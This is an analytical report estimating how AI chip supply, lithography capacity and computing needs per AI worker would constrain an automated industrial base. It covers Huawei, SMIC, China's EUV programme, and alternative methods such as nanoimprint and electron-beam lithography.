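The same server could run 30 robots day and night, each working more hours than four people combined. The server hardware would cost about $9,000 per robot, compared with $30,000 for the robot's body in Binder's central case.

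### What a gigawatt of chips could do

Binder's server draws about 12 kW, so a gigawatt would power about 83,000 such servers. If each does the work of 130 people, together they would do the work of about 11 million. Production at Patel's limit of 200 gigawatts of AI chips a year by 2030 would add the equivalent of about 2.2 billion workers a year.

The table repeats the calculation for other amounts of computing power. The last column uses Patel's figure of roughly $10 billion a year to rent a gigawatt of AI chips.

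| Computing power to match one brain | Full-time workers per gigawatt | Workers added by 200 gigawatts | Rent per worker per year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 PFLOP/s (bottom of Carlsmith's range) | 1.1 billion | 220 billion | $9 |
| 1 PFLOP/s | 11 million | 2.2 billion | $900 |
| 10 PFLOP/s | 1.1 million | 220 million | $9,000 |
| 100 PFLOP/s (top of the range) | 110,000 | 22 million | $90,000 |

The rents are a reason to doubt the bottom row, because full automation assumes competitive costs. Binder values labour at $30 an hour, or $60,000 for a full-time year, so an AI worker that needed $90,000 of computing would cost more than the person it replaced, even before counting the robot body. Rents include large profits for chip designers and cloud companies, so a base that made its own chips would pay less. Still, if AI ever does ordinary factory work at a competitive cost, it will probably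 either need much less than 100 PFLOP/s or use chips much cheaper than those of 2026.

Patel says that a model of a given size gets about ten times cheaper every year. At that rate, a hundredfold excess would disappear in two years, but he adds that reaching a new frontier costs at least as much as before.

The amount of computing power per worker also determines when chips would start to limit growth. Suppose the number of AI workers doubles every year and chip supply stays at 200 gigawatts a year. Chips start to limit growth once the base runs on 200 gigawatts, because the next doubling would use a full year's supply. At 1 PFLOP/s per worker, that happens at 2.2 billion workers, which a base starting with a million would reach after about eleven doublings. At 100 PFLOP/s, it happens at 22 million workers, after about four and a half doublings. Each tenfold increase in computing power per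 worker brings the limit forward by a little over three doublings.

### What the calculation leaves out

Cooling and networking also use power. A data centre draws roughly twice the rated power of its AI chips, according to Epoch AI's *AI Chip Sales*. Eight chips of about 1 kW each therefore need about 16 kW instead of 12, which lowers the figure to about 8 million workers per gigawatt.

OpenAI's actual fleet yields a similar estimate. Epoch AI measures computing capacity in H100-equivalents (H100e). One H100e is the capacity of an Nvidia H100, a 2022 AI chip that performs about 2 PFLOP/s. OpenAI had 1.9 gigawatts of capacity at the end of 2025, which Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026) converts to about 1.7 million H100e. At 1 PFLOP/s per brain, that is about 8 million workers per gigawatt. The fleet is less efficient than Binder's server partly because it includes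 older chips, which OpenAI rents on multi-year contracts, according to Epoch AI's *AI Chip Users Documentation*.

Newer chips raise the figure. Epoch AI finds that leading AI chips do about 40% more computation per watt each year. If that continued, a 2030 chip would do nearly four times as much per watt as a 2026 chip. Patel's 200 gigawatts could then run several billion workers a year at 1 PFLOP/s each.

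Memory, data transfer or software may be scarcer than arithmetic, though. Carlsmith assumed that the computer had enough memory and could move data fast enough, but warned that these often limit AI and brain models in practice. He also assumed the right software, which "may be very hard to create". According to Epoch AI, high-bandwidth memory was perhaps the tightest constraint on making AI chips in late 2025. A count of operations could therefore overstate how many workers a given supply of chips can run.

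Estimates of the computing power needed to copy the brain in detail are much higher. AI Impacts' *Brain performance in FLOPS* lists figures from 10^18 FLOP/s, for simulating a network of neurons, to 10^25 FLOP/s, for simulating the brain's chemistry. These figures matter little here, because an AI does not need to copy the brain in detail to do industrial work such as welding.

Factories would also compete with other users of AI chips. In 2025 OpenAI divided its computing power about evenly between research and serving customers, according to Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026). Technology companies use many more chips to choose the posts and advertisements people see. If a worker's computing cost only $900 a year, factories could outbid most of these users, and the price of chips would rise. At $90,000 a year they could outbid hardly anyone. Even at the lower cost,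 factories would be least likely to outbid AI research, because a company might value getting better AI sooner above almost any factory.

Some of the chips would have to go into the robots. Patel expects a large model in a data centre to plan a robot's work and send it instructions up to perhaps ten times a second, while a small model on board controls the movements. He thinks the on-board model needs a leading-edge chip because robots have little power to spare. At the efficiency of Binder's server, 1 PFLOP/s of computing takes about 400 watts, while the robot's body uses about 1 kW. Leaving the planning to a data centre therefore saves a lot of battery power, but millions of humanoids would still take some leading-edge chips away from data centres.

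### Chips made without EUV

Patel's interviewer suggested that if EUV machines ran short, chipmakers could go back to 7 nm chips, which fabs can make with DUV machines alone. He guessed that old 7 nm lines might add 50 or 100 gigawatts of AI chips.

A DUV machine cannot print the finest lines of a 7 nm chip in one pass, so fabs use multi-patterning. In the simplest version, the fab prints every other line, etches it into the wafer, and then prints the missing lines in the gaps. In another version, which needs only one pass for the dense lines, the fab prints widely spaced ridges, coats their sides with a thin film, and etches away the ridges, leaving two thin walls where each ridge stood. Repeating the process gives four walls per ridge. Every round adds steps that can damage the wafer, and separately printed patterns have to line up to within a few nanometres. A layer that needs four exposures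 also takes four times as much lithography time.

China has gone furthest with this method because export controls deny it EUV machines. SMIC's best mass-production process fits 113 million transistors into a square millimetre, about half as many as TSMC's 3 nm process, according to Epoch AI. A teardown of a Huawei phone chip made this way showed progress in density but a large gap in efficiency (Lee, *Huawei Kirin 9030 shows SMIC's 7nm gains and ongoing efficiency gap*, 2026).

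Defects are a particular problem for AI chips because the chips are large. If 70% of SMIC's 137 mm² phone chips worked, the same density of defects would leave only 12% of 800 mm² chips working. Probably for this reason, Huawei builds its newest AI processors from two pieces of silicon of about 400 mm² each, down from 665 mm² in the previous model.

Epoch AI expects Huawei to make about 1.5 million AI chips in 2026, equivalent in computing power to 880,000 Nvidia H100s (H100e). Nvidia's output comes to about 23 million H100e. If matching a human brain takes 1 PFLOP/s, Huawei's chips would run about 7.6 million AI workers on paper. About 510,000 of the chips depend on foreign memory that Chinese firms stockpiled or smuggled. The other 990,000 could use Chinese memory and would run about 4 million workers.

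Memory is the main limit on Huawei's output, ahead of lithography, according to Epoch AI. China's other chip designers may be limited by manufacturing capacity instead. Liang and Li (2026), in *China's AI chip race leaves 15 chipmakers chasing SMIC's 7nm capacity*, report that about 15 Chinese firms are competing for SMIC's limited 7 nm capacity, which they call a more immediate constraint than chip design. Both accounts could be right, since a shortage of memory for Huawei doesn't mean that SMIC has wafers to spare. All of China's 7 nm and 14 nm capacity also still depends on ASML's DUV machines, according to Patel.

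Patel's main objection to older chips is that comparing arithmetic speeds makes them look better than they are. A large AI model doesn't fit on one chip. DeepSeek, a Chinese AI company, ran its model on 160 chips at a time, and those chips constantly exchanged data. Data moves at tens or hundreds of terabytes a second within a chip, about one between neighbouring chips, and about a tenth of one between racks. A 7 nm design spreads the same work over more chips, so more of the data has to move over the slower connections.

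His example compares two generations of Nvidia chips, Hopper and Blackwell. Blackwell does arithmetic two or three times as fast as Hopper, but it does about 20 times as much work when both run large Chinese models at 100 tokens (words or word fragments) a second for each user.

This is good evidence that arithmetic speed is a poor guide to performance, but weaker evidence against 7 nm, because Hopper and Blackwell use the same process node. The gap between them comes from better networking and design, some of which engineers could carry over to a new 7 nm chip. Patel accepts that but thinks other features of the newest chips would be impossible at 7 nm. The gap would probably also be smaller at lower speeds, though these might suit an AI that plans tomorrow's deliveries better than one that steers a robot. Software also matters a great deal. Epoch AI cites a test in which two programs, running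 on the same Nvidia hardware at about the same speed per user, differed almost fivefold in output.

Huawei tries to make up for its weaker chips by connecting more of them. One current system links 384 chips, compared with 72 in an Nvidia rack, and another planned for late 2026 will link 8,192. Epoch AI thinks this could narrow the gap in practice but sees too little evidence to conclude that it closes the gap. Using more chips also takes more electricity. Huawei's data centre at Horinger, in Inner Mongolia, has 81,000 H100e on 170 megawatts, according to Epoch AI's *Huawei Horinger*. That is about 480,000 H100e per gigawatt, roughly half what OpenAI's fleet achieves.

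The number of chips an industrial base needs therefore depends heavily on how much computing power each automated worker requires. Suppose 7 nm chips deliver only a tenth of the performance that their rated arithmetic speed suggests. If each worker needs 1 PFLOP/s, Huawei's 990,000 chips this year would still run about 400,000 workers, and a hundred times as many chips would run 40 million. If each needs 100 PFLOP/s, this year's chips would run only 4,000 workers, and an automated economy could hardly start without leading-edge chips.

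### The chips that already exist

The five largest designers had shipped about 20 million AI chips by late 2025, according to Epoch AI. Those chips had the computing power of about 20 million H100 equivalents (H100e), of which 12 to 16 million were probably running. If matching a human brain takes 1 PFLOP/s, 16 million H100e could do the work of about 140 million people, but only 1.4 million if it takes 100 PFLOP/s.

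In the early years of a robot boom, the existing stock of AI chips might be enough. Today's annual output of reducers could supply 500,000 humanoids. If each robot needed 1 PFLOP/s, running them all day and night would take 250,000 H100e, less than 2% of the chips in operation at the end of 2025. At 100 PFLOP/s each, they would need 25 million H100e, more than all the AI chips sold by then. Chips would therefore run out before reducers only if robots needed computing power near the top of Carlsmith's range.

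The stock of AI chips roughly tripled in 2025, and Epoch AI expects similar growth in 2026. Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle owned 71% of it at the end of 2025, according to Epoch AI. A government that could direct these companies would start with far more AI workers than one that had to buy chips on the open market.

AI chips last for several years, so a builder can also stockpile them. Suppose a base starts with 100,000 AI workers, doubles every year, and has bought a million H100e in advance. At 1 PFLOP/s per brain, the stockpile is enough for 8.7 million workers, which covers more than six years of growth. At 100 PFLOP/s, it is too small even for the first 100,000.

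China has shown how fast a country can stockpile. Its companies bought about 13 million stacks of high-bandwidth memory in the last few months of 2024, before American export controls took effect. That supply has sustained about two years of production in a fast-growing industry, and Epoch AI expects it to run out in 2026.

### Importing the hardest parts

A nearly self-sufficient factory could make its heavy parts and import its chips. In 1980 a NASA summer study, published as *Advanced Automation for Space Missions*, designed a lunar factory on this principle. A seed factory of about 100 tonnes would mine lunar soil and build a copy of itself in about a year. The designers expected it to make 90 to 96% of its own mass. Earth would supply the remaining "vitamin parts", which were light but hard to make, such as chips and precision instruments.

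Later designs also rely on outside parts. RepRap, a 3D printer that prints many of its own parts, uses bought motors and electronics, which its makers also call vitamins. *Affordable, Rapid Bootstrapping of the Space Industry and Solar System Civilization* (Metzger et al., 2013) describes a lunar industry that would grow from as little as 12 tonnes of equipment over about 20 years, importing its chips at first and making them only in the last stages.

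Chips suit this role because they are worth so much for their weight. An eight-chip server weighs about 140 kg and could run 30 robots day and night, which works out to less than 5 kg of server per robot. The robot and its share of the factory and power station weigh far more, but an ordinary industrial economy could make most of that at home.

Imports can give a country more computing power than years of its own production. If the United States exported three million of Nvidia's H200 chips to China in 2026, China would gain more computing power than it could produce domestically until 2028 or 2029, according to the Council on Foreign Relations' *China's AI Chip Deficit*. At 1 PFLOP/s per brain, those chips would run about 26 million workers.

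Importing chips does not remove the bottleneck, because the imports have to grow as fast as the base. A lunar factory that bought 5 tonnes of parts for every 100 tonnes it added would need 5,000 tonnes of parts in the year it grew from 100,000 tonnes to 200,000. A small base can double many times before its orders take up much of its suppliers' output. Once it is large, it can grow only as fast as that output does, unless it takes chips from other customers.

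### Secret and blockaded builders

The dependence on chips gives outsiders some warning and some control. Someone building an industrial base in secret has to obtain the chips unnoticed and hide the data centre that runs them. Whether that is possible depends mostly on the computing power per worker. At 1 PFLOP/s per brain, 87,000 AI workers would need 10,000 H100e and about 11 megawatts, no more than many ordinary factories use. At 100 PFLOP/s, they would need a million H100e and the output of a large power station.

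Obtaining 10,000 H100e in secret looks easy, since smugglers have moved far more. Epoch AI estimates that they brought between 290,000 and 1.6 million H100e into China by the end of 2025, with a median of 660,000, about a third of the country's computing power. In 2024 Huawei also bought about $500 million of wafers from TSMC through a shell company. The wide range of the smuggling estimate shows how little outsiders can see. ChinaTalk's *How Much Compute Does China Have?* argues that the American government cannot know how China uses its computing power unless sellers must check who their customers are.

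Large data centres are easier to find. Epoch AI's *AI data centers* tracks them with satellite images and building permits, and the sites it covers hold about 44% of the world's AI computing power. Intelligence agencies presumably know of more.

A blockaded builder would still have its existing chips, so its AI workers would keep working. Their number would stop growing once every chip was in use, unless engineers found ways to do the same work with less computing. The builder could still add presses, furnaces and other machines that need little AI. A blockade would therefore limit growth far more if it began before the builder had stockpiled chips.

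Such a blockade would matter most in Taiwan because of TSMC's fabs. Patel thinks that without Taiwan, the rest of the world might add only 10 to 20 gigawatts of AI chips a year by the end of the decade, instead of hundreds. At 1 PFLOP/s per brain, those chips would still run 110 to 220 million new workers a year, enough for several years of very fast industrial growth. At 100 PFLOP/s, they would run only 1 to 2 million. Replacing the lost fabs would also be harder because chipmaking machines themselves contain chips from Taiwan.

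## How much could advanced AI speed up chip-making as it is done now?

AI that took over all the chip industry's office work tomorrow would probably add little to chip output within three years, because chipmakers have already started most of the fabs and ordered most of the machines that will determine output by then. The effect could be large over a longer period, depending on whether AI could help toolmakers expand and how quickly engineers can learn from wafers that take three months to make.

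### The Samsung engineer's estimate

The Samsung engineer cited earlier, who builds AI systems for a fab, has tried to estimate how much faster chip-making capacity would grow over the next two to three years with advanced AI. The engineer imagines AI that can do all digital office work at ten times human speed, then adds capable humanoid robots. The doubling times in the table follow from the engineer's growth rates.

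| | Growth per year without such AI | Growth per year with it | Doubling time without | Doubling time with |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All chips | 7% | 8.4 to 9.1% | 10.2 years | 8.0 to 8.6 years |
| Advanced chips | 14% | 16.8 to 18.2% | 5.3 years | 4.1 to 4.5 years |

After three years, the world would have at most 6% more chip-making capacity than it would have had anyway, and at most 11% more capacity for advanced chips.

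The engineer starts from SEMI's growth forecasts and raises them by 20 to 30%. That increase is, by the engineer's own description, a guess based on experience and on how long fabs have taken to expand in the past, not the result of a model. The engineer is 70 to 80% confident in the account of what holds fabs back, but much less confident about what advanced AI could do.

The engineer expects AI to help most with mental work, such as tracing defects to their causes or planning the production line, and expects some of this work to go 100 to 1,000 times as fast. But ASML's suppliers would still have to add capacity, and crews would still have to wait for concrete to harden. Fabs also run new equipment for weeks or months to expose faults that appear only with use.

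Robots add little in this account because purpose-built machines already move and process the wafers in a leading-edge fab, and people mostly do repairs. A robot that fitted the wrong seal could cause enormous losses, so a fab would want months of trials before trusting one. Even perfect robots might raise output by less than 1%, by reducing scrap. The engineer also doesn't think a shortage of technicians is a serious limit, since entry-level training takes eight to ten weeks and full qualification about two years.

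### Why three years is a short test

A leading-edge fab started on the day the AI arrived would still be under construction or ramping up three years later, so it would add almost nothing to the engineer's figures. The engineer wanted to know about the next decade, but the estimate covers only the early years, before new projects could make a difference.

The engineer also assumes that ASML will go on making about 65 EUV machines a year, and that AI could not quickly raise that number. ASML now plans to make 30% more in 2027 and perhaps another 30% in 2028 because of customer demand. Those plans would increase the number of machines in use by about 25% a year, faster than the growth the engineer estimates for advanced chips with AI and robots included. The two growth rates are not quite comparable, since newer nodes need more EUV exposures per wafer, but the 14% baseline looks too low for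 the late 2020s.

The next table compares four paths for the number of standard EUV machines in use, assuming that the AI arrives at the start of 2027, too late to change the plan for 85 machines that year.

| EUV machines made per year | In use at the end of 2029 | In use at the end of 2032 |
|---|---|---|
| Stays at 65 | 535 | 730 |
| Grows by 30% a year | 680 | 1,420 |
| Grows by 50% a year from 2028 | 740 | 2,110 |
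| Doubles every year from 2028 | 935 | 5,700 |

If AI let ASML double its output every year, the world would have only 37% more machines after three years than if output grew a steady 30% a year, but four times as many after six. The engineer could therefore be about right for the first three years but badly wrong over the decade.

The engineer says the conclusion would change if ASML went from making 65 machines a year to more than 200 within two years. That would show that the obstacles were mainly organisational. If output grew 30% a year, ASML would pass 200 in 2031 without help from advanced AI.

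### Could AI help the toolmakers expand?

The engineer's argument against robots is about work inside a finished fab. Far more people build fabs or make the equipment for them. ASML alone has 44,000 employees, and building the shell and cleanroom of one fab takes 30 to 40 million hours of work.

AI could affect chip-making before good robots exist. Forethought expects a phase in which AI directs human workers, who might wear cameras and microphones and get advice as they work. It estimates that physical output would rise about tenfold, because workers would be twice as productive, firms would be three times as well run, and twice as many people would do manual jobs once office work disappears.

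Those figures compare average workers and firms with the best ones, and ASML and Zeiss are presumably among the best already. Advice through a headset also does not shorten the time it takes to polish and measure a mirror. A much smaller gain would still matter, because doubling the output of the lithography supply chain would equal more than two and a half years of growth at 30%.

For the later phase, in which robots do the work, Forethought starts from the fact that US manufacturing in 2022 produced about half the value of the buildings and machines it used. At that rate, it could in principle replace its capital in two years. Forethought thinks AI control might shorten this by a factor of two to four. The calculation ignores labour costs, but running factories day and night would roughly offset them.

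ASML's sales in 2025 were about 20 times its capital investment, so by that measure it looks easy to expand. But these figures leave out how long Zeiss needs to build another measuring station.

Forethought expects the extra cost of building quickly to be small if the number of robots doubles every two years. That is growth of 41% a year, not far above what ASML already plans. Reaching that pace might only require suppliers to start new workshops before orders arrive. AI could help by planning for thousands of small suppliers at once, though someone would still have to accept the risk of a slump in demand.

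Toolmakers can also raise the output of each machine. ASML has tested a pre-series EUV system that raises the power of its light source from 600 to 1,000 watts, partly by firing its laser at the tin 300,000 times a second. According to Heise's *EUV Lithography*, the technology should be ready for mass production by 2030 and let a machine print 330 wafers an hour, about 50% more than now. An ASML spokesperson says no obstacles to industrialising it remain, according to Bits&Chips' *ASML hits 1000 W in EUV source proof of concept*. A 50% gain over four years is about 11% a year. The higher power needs no extra sets of mirrors, which are probably the scarcest part, though the mirrors will have to cope with more heat.

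### How fast a fab can learn

A new fab can have every machine in place and still produce mostly scrap until its engineers raise the yield, which has usually taken one to two years at the leading edge.

Suppose each round of learning takes 90 days to make the wafers and 30 days to analyse them and plan the next test. A fab that needs six rounds then takes 720 days, about two years. The table shows how various improvements would change that. The numbers are illustrative, but the proportions are realistic enough to compare the options.

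| Improvement | Time for the whole ramp |
|---|---|
| None | 720 days |
| Analysis is ten times as fast | 558 days |
| Half as many rounds | 360 days |
| Wafers take 30 days instead of 90 | 360 days |
| All three | 99 days |

Faster thinking alone speeds up learning by less than a third. AI would help more by reducing the number of rounds needed or getting wafers through the fab sooner.

A wafer on a 3 nm process goes through about 70 rounds of lithography in 90 days, so each round, including coating and etching, takes about 1.3 days. Wafers spend much of that time waiting for a free machine. Fabs already move urgent batches ahead in the queue, and a fab that prioritized learning over output could keep enough machines idle that test wafers never waited. It therefore seems possible to cut production time to a third, which is also the reduction Binder assumes for an automated economy. This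 would be expensive because the machines left idle cost so much.

Engineers can also run a wafer through only a few dozen steps of the process and measure the result within days. This works for a fault whose cause and effect both fall within those steps. It would miss the problem the Samsung engineer worries about, in which a change at step 50 causes defects at step 350.

Testing more wafers at once helps when no test depends on the result of another. An engineer who wants to check 100 settings can give different wafers different combinations and get all the answers after one cycle. With the right combinations, 128 wafers are enough to separate the effects of 127 settings if those effects simply add up, but in chip-making they often do not. A process with 1,000 steps has about 500,000 pairs of steps that could interfere with each other, so engineers have to guess which pairs to test. And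 when one defect hides another, they have to fix the first before they can see the second, however many wafers they run.

Small improvements also take a lot of chips to detect. An engineer needs about 25,000 chips from each process setting to tell a yield of 80% from one of 81% with the usual statistical confidence. A wafer holds about 65 of the largest AI chips, so each setting takes nearly 400 wafers. A large fab can spare that many, but a new one may not be able to. Some faults appear only at high volume, so patterns that print well on test wafers can fail once the fab is processing 1,000 wafers a day.

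**Simulation.** Chipmakers already rely on simulation where they understand the physics well. Before making a mask, they calculate how light will spread around its edges and adjust the pattern to compensate. Plasma etching, chemical residues and stray particles are much harder to predict. The Samsung engineer thinks that replacing test wafers would take an almost perfect simulation of matter at the nanometre scale, and doubts that AI could provide one. That is probably true of replacing every test wafer, but a rough simulation could still rule out most bad settings and so reduce the number of test rounds. It would not help with problems whose causes the fab's sensors never record, which the engineer says are common. Those require better measuring equipment, which would have to be built.

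AI might also learn to choose experiments better than engineers do, so a fab might need far fewer rounds of them. AI could practise this skill most easily on AI research, but what it learned there might not carry over directly to chip-making.

Computers record everything about an AI experiment and can usually repeat its result on demand, whereas two wafers made with the same settings can come out differently because a machine has drifted. A model can also learn about AI research from a huge public literature, while chipmakers keep their process data secret. Calendar time is also often the limit in a fab, since even an efficient experimenter who needs six rounds in sequence has to wait for six sets of wafers.

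An AI system inside a chip company, however, would have the secret data and could study every wafer the company had ever made. TSMC or Samsung would be much better placed than any outsider to find out whether these skills transfer.

### AI in fabs and chip design today

The gains companies have published so far are mostly in computing and design. In May 2025 Google DeepMind reported that AlphaEvolve, an AI system that writes and tests programs, had found a simpler version of an arithmetic circuit, which Google adopted for a coming generation of its own AI chips. Later that year a TSMC manager described design software that did in five minutes what took a human designer two days. Nvidia reported in October 2025 that its hardware and software had sped up Samsung's mask calculations 20-fold.

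None of these companies has shown that AI made a fab produce many more wafers. Fabs use AI to spot defects and adjust machines, and chipmakers seldom publish their yields, so there may be gains that outsiders cannot see. Better yield is also a one-time gain. Raising it from 70% to 90% gives 29% more chips from the same wafers, which equals about four months of growth for an industrial base that doubles every year.

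Chip designs, by contrast, can keep improving, and each improvement gets more computing out of the same fabs. *Three Types of Intelligence Explosion*, by Davidson and colleagues at Forethought, describes one feedback loop in which AI improves AI software, another in which AI improves chip technology, and a third in which AI and robots produce more chips. More computing power means more AI workers, who can make further improvements. The paper estimates that the delay in the chip-technology loop is months, since a chipmaker can print a new design on existing machines.

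That delay fits chip design better than the rest of chip technology. A reader objected that better lithography takes longer and often needs new fabs, and Forethought agreed.

Better chip design could still greatly reduce the need for new fabs. Performance per AI chip has risen about 1.6-fold a year, which doubles the computing power from a fixed number of chips every 18 months. If AI doubled the pace of design improvements, computing power would double every nine months with no new fabs. That would be fast enough for an industrial base that doubles every year, at least for the chips that run its AI workers. Faster design would help much less with motor controllers and power transistors.

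Some of the past progress, though, came from larger chips and newer nodes, which depend on new machines. Forethought also cites an estimate that each halving of costs in chips has taken only a fifth of a doubling in effort, compared with about three doublings in the economy as a whole. It regards chips as an outlier, and nobody knows how long progress would stay this easy if the machines stopped improving.

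### China's attempt to rebuild the EUV machine

Since 2019 China has been trying to reproduce ASML's extreme ultraviolet (EUV) lithography machine, the hardest tool in a fab to copy, with plenty of money and people but no help from ASML. Its programme is the nearest thing to an experiment on whether effort alone is enough to copy such a tool.

Reuters' *Inside China's 'Manhattan Project' to rival Western chip power* (2025) describes China's effort to build its own EUV machine. The United States began pressing the Netherlands in 2018 to keep EUV machines out of China, and ASML has never sold one there. In 2019 China began recruiting chip specialists working abroad, with signing bonuses that started at $420,000 to $700,000. Huawei helps coordinate thousands of engineers across companies and state institutes. In early 2025 a team in Shenzhen that included former ASML engineers finished a prototype.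 It fills nearly a whole factory floor and generates EUV light, but by December 2025 it had not made a working chip.

The Chinese government wants working chips from the prototype by 2028, but people close to the project told Reuters that 2030 was more realistic. ASML took 18 years to get from its first prototype in 2001 to commercial chips in 2019. China would be doing the same in three to five years, or about 11 years counting from the start of its recruitment drive. Jeff Koch, a SemiAnalysis analyst who used to work at ASML, thinks the project is technically feasible and says China is not "starting from zero".

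*Chinese chipmaking tool roadmaps examined* (James, 2026) reports that the prototype had still made no chips by August 2026. In September, Huawei's Richard Yu told foreign journalists that China was still developing EUV machines and relied on DUV in the meantime (IT之家, *余承东：EUV光刻机是制造先进芯片的关键，国内目前正在研发*, 2026).

In October a start-up called Langdao Silex showed a separate EUV light source. The company, which came out of a Tsinghua University laboratory in 2024, says that 90% of the components are Chinese and that it needs three to five years to commercialise the source (Tom's Hardware, *China startup demoes prototype EUV light source*). Li (2026), in *China's 90%-localized EUV light source debuts at 15W*, names output power and long-term stability as the main difficulties. The source produces 15 watts, enough to print perhaps five to ten wafers an hour. That is about a fortieth of the power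 of ASML's current sources. ASML's sources produced roughly 15 watts around 2011 and took about six more years to reach 250 watts.

Experts disagree about how soon a complete machine could follow. Those quoted in *China talks up EUV progress, but gap with ASML remains wide* (Jo, 2026) doubt that China can develop a viable one within ten years. Ahn Jin-ho, an EUV specialist at Hanyang University in Seoul, suspects that the announcements are partly meant to persuade Washington that export controls are pointless. He says China claimed to have an advanced DUV machine a few years ago, but he has not heard of anyone using it in mass production. Jensen Huang, the head of Nvidia, expects China to have advanced lithography of its own by 2030 (Tom's Hardware, *Jensen Huang thinks China will develop its own advanced lithography chipmaking tools*). However, he wants to sell chips to China, which gives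 him a reason to call the controls futile.

China has moved faster with immersion DUV machines, which put a film of water between the lens and the wafer to print finer lines. In June 2026 the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, expected commercial-scale Chinese production in the mid-2030s. A month later a state-backed company in Shanghai had begun making the machines (ChinaTechNews.com, *'Mid-2030s at the earliest'*, 2026). Chipmakers are now testing the first five in their fabs (DIGITIMES, *China's 28nm DUV lithography enters fab validation*, 2026). About 20 are planned for 2027 (James, *China begins mass production of homegrown immersion chipmaking machines*, 2026).

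The forecast may still be right about commercial scale, since ASML can make 130 of its best DUV machines a year. Stanciuc (2026), in *China's answer to ASML runs on German lenses*, relays a Financial Times report that China's flagship DUV machine uses lenses that Zeiss sells only to ASML. If the new machines need those lenses too, China cannot make many machines until it learns to make its own lenses.

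Optics are the weak point of China's EUV prototype as well. Reuters' sources say the prototype lags behind ASML's machines largely because the team cannot get optics like Zeiss's. A state institute in Changchun built an optical system good enough to run the prototype and has advertised "uncapped" salaries for lithography researchers, but its optics still need a lot of work. AI could supply engineering labor in abundance, but China already has many engineers working long hours, with some Huawei staff sleeping at work during the week, and that has not been enough so far.

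The contribution of ASML's former employees to the project was harder to replace. The same sources say that reverse-engineering the machines would have been nearly impossible without these employees. One recruit, Lin Nan, used to lead ASML's work on light source technology, and his current research clearly builds on his more than five years at the company, according to Asia Times.

China's schedule is a poor guide to how long an automated industrial base would need if it had the cooperation of ASML and Zeiss, because the base would start with their drawings, suppliers and experienced staff. The schedule is a better guide for a base without that help. Even with ten times as much engineering effort, that base would have to make its own mirrors, each of which takes months, and find their flaws.

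AI systems might pick up some of the missing skill by watching people work. In the Shenzhen project, about 100 recent graduates take apart and reassemble lithography parts with a camera over each desk. An AI would need recordings like these to learn the work, and ASML and Zeiss could make much better ones.

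## Could chips be made without today's lithography machines?

An industrial base could already make coarse chips without ASML, because Canon and Nikon sell lithography machines for them. No method except EUV can yet print the finest layers of an advanced processor in volume. Several others have printed narrow enough lines, but they are too slow or leave too many defects to compete. A fast-growing base might use a machine that today's chipmakers would reject, so it matters how slow or defect-prone each method is.

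### Stamping the pattern

Nanoimprint lithography presses a stamp into a liquid coating on the wafer. Koch and Patel's *Nanoimprint Lithography* (2025) describes Canon's version. An inkjet printer covers one field of the wafer with droplets, and the machine presses a quartz stamp carved with the circuit pattern into them. A flash of ultraviolet light hardens the liquid, the machine lifts the stamp, and the wafer moves to the next field. Each imprint takes about 1.3 seconds, so one unit can print at most 25 wafers an hour. Canon sells four units together, probably for about a tenth of the price of an EUV machine.

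Stamping a pattern onto a chip requires no lens, so the wavelength of light does not limit the detail. DNP, a Japanese printing company, has made a stamp with lines 10 nm wide. But the pattern on the stamp must be the same size as the finished one, whereas a lithography machine shrinks the pattern on its mask to a quarter of its size.

Such fine structures break when a machine presses them into a wafer every second or so. Customers who have tried Canon's machine told Koch and Patel that a stamp lasts about 50 wafers, compared with well over 100,000 for an ordinary mask. Canon's Doug Resnick gives a figure of 80 lots, or about 2,000 wafers, in *Metrology Requirements for Nanoimprint Lithography* (2026). The customers' figure is probably closer to current practice, since memory makers such as Kioxia and Micron would profit from a cheap rival to EUV.

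A stamp's lifetime matters because fabs have to check stamps for flaws. If a stamp lasts 50 wafers, a printing unit uses one up every two hours, about as long as it takes to inspect one, so each unit would need its own inspection machine. If a stamp lasts 2,000 wafers, one inspection machine could serve 40 units. Making stamps is faster than inspecting them. Canon designed its copying machine to make four an hour, enough for eight printing units even at the shorter lifetime.

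Defects ruin large chips more often than small ones. In five months of tests, Canon found at most 0.03 random defects per square centimetre in each printed layer. If a chip had 20 layers at that rate and any defect ruined it, 94% of 0.1 cm² chips would work, but only 55% of 1 cm² chips and fewer than 1% of 8 cm² AI chips. Resnick says the defect rate is low enough to mass-produce flash memory, which can tolerate some bad cells.

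Canon's machine also aligns too loosely for the finest layers, with an average error of about 2.4 nm, compared with 0.9 nm for ASML's latest EUV machines. *How to Kill 2 Monopolies with 1 Tool* (Patel, Koch and colleagues, 2025) gives a rule of thumb that the error should be about a tenth of the feature size, which would make Canon's machine suitable for features of about 24 nm.

Canon launched its first nanoimprint machine in 2023 after more than twenty years of work and hopes to sell 10 to 20 a year (van Gerven, 2025, *Nanoimprint lithography won’t compete with EUV anytime soon*). In June 2026 the Chinese start-up Prinano said it had stamped optical chips, which carry signals as light, on 200 mm wafers at a tenth of the usual cost (Uko, 2026, *Chinese startup claims photonic chip production without DUV lithography*). Outsiders doubt that the method will work as well in large volumes or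 for other chips.

### Writing with electrons

An electron beam can draw a circuit directly in the wafer's coating, without a mask or mirrors. Chipmakers already use electron beams to make masks. IMS Nanofabrication's *Our products* lists a mask writer with 262,144 beams, a resolution of 14 nm and a maximum total current of 1 microampere (µA). The machine takes up to ten hours to write one mask.

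A 300 mm wafer is much larger than a mask. Suppose its coating needs 30 microcoulombs (µC) of charge per square centimetre:

wafer area = π × (15 cm)² ≈ 707 cm²

charge needed = 707 × 30 ≈ 21,200 µC

time at 1 µA = 21,200 seconds ≈ 5.9 hours

That is the time for one fully exposed layer. Patel estimates that an EUV machine prints roughly 75 wafers an hour, so matching it would take about 440 of these electron-beam machines, or about 220 if the pattern covered only half the wafer.

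More beams help only if they increase the total current. Each beam in the IMS machine carries about 3.8 millionths of a microampere, and the table assumes that the current per beam stays the same.

| Number of beams | Total current | Time per fully exposed layer | Machines needed to match one EUV machine |
|---|---|---|---|
| 262,144 | 1 µA | 5.9 hours | 440 |
| 590,000 | 2.3 µA | 2.6 hours | 200 |
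| 10 million | 38 µA | 9 minutes | 12 |
| 116 million | 440 µA | 48 seconds | 1 |

IMS's latest design has 590,000 beams, according to Technikum Wien, a university in Vienna. Going much further is difficult because electrons repel one another, so a stronger current through one set of lenses blurs the pattern. Engineers can avoid this by putting many small electron columns side by side. To match an EUV machine's speed with columns of 1 µA each, they would need 440 of them above one wafer, about 13 mm apart. If the machine divided the wafer into 10 nm squares, it would also need data fast enough to switch its beams on or off about 15 trillion times a second.

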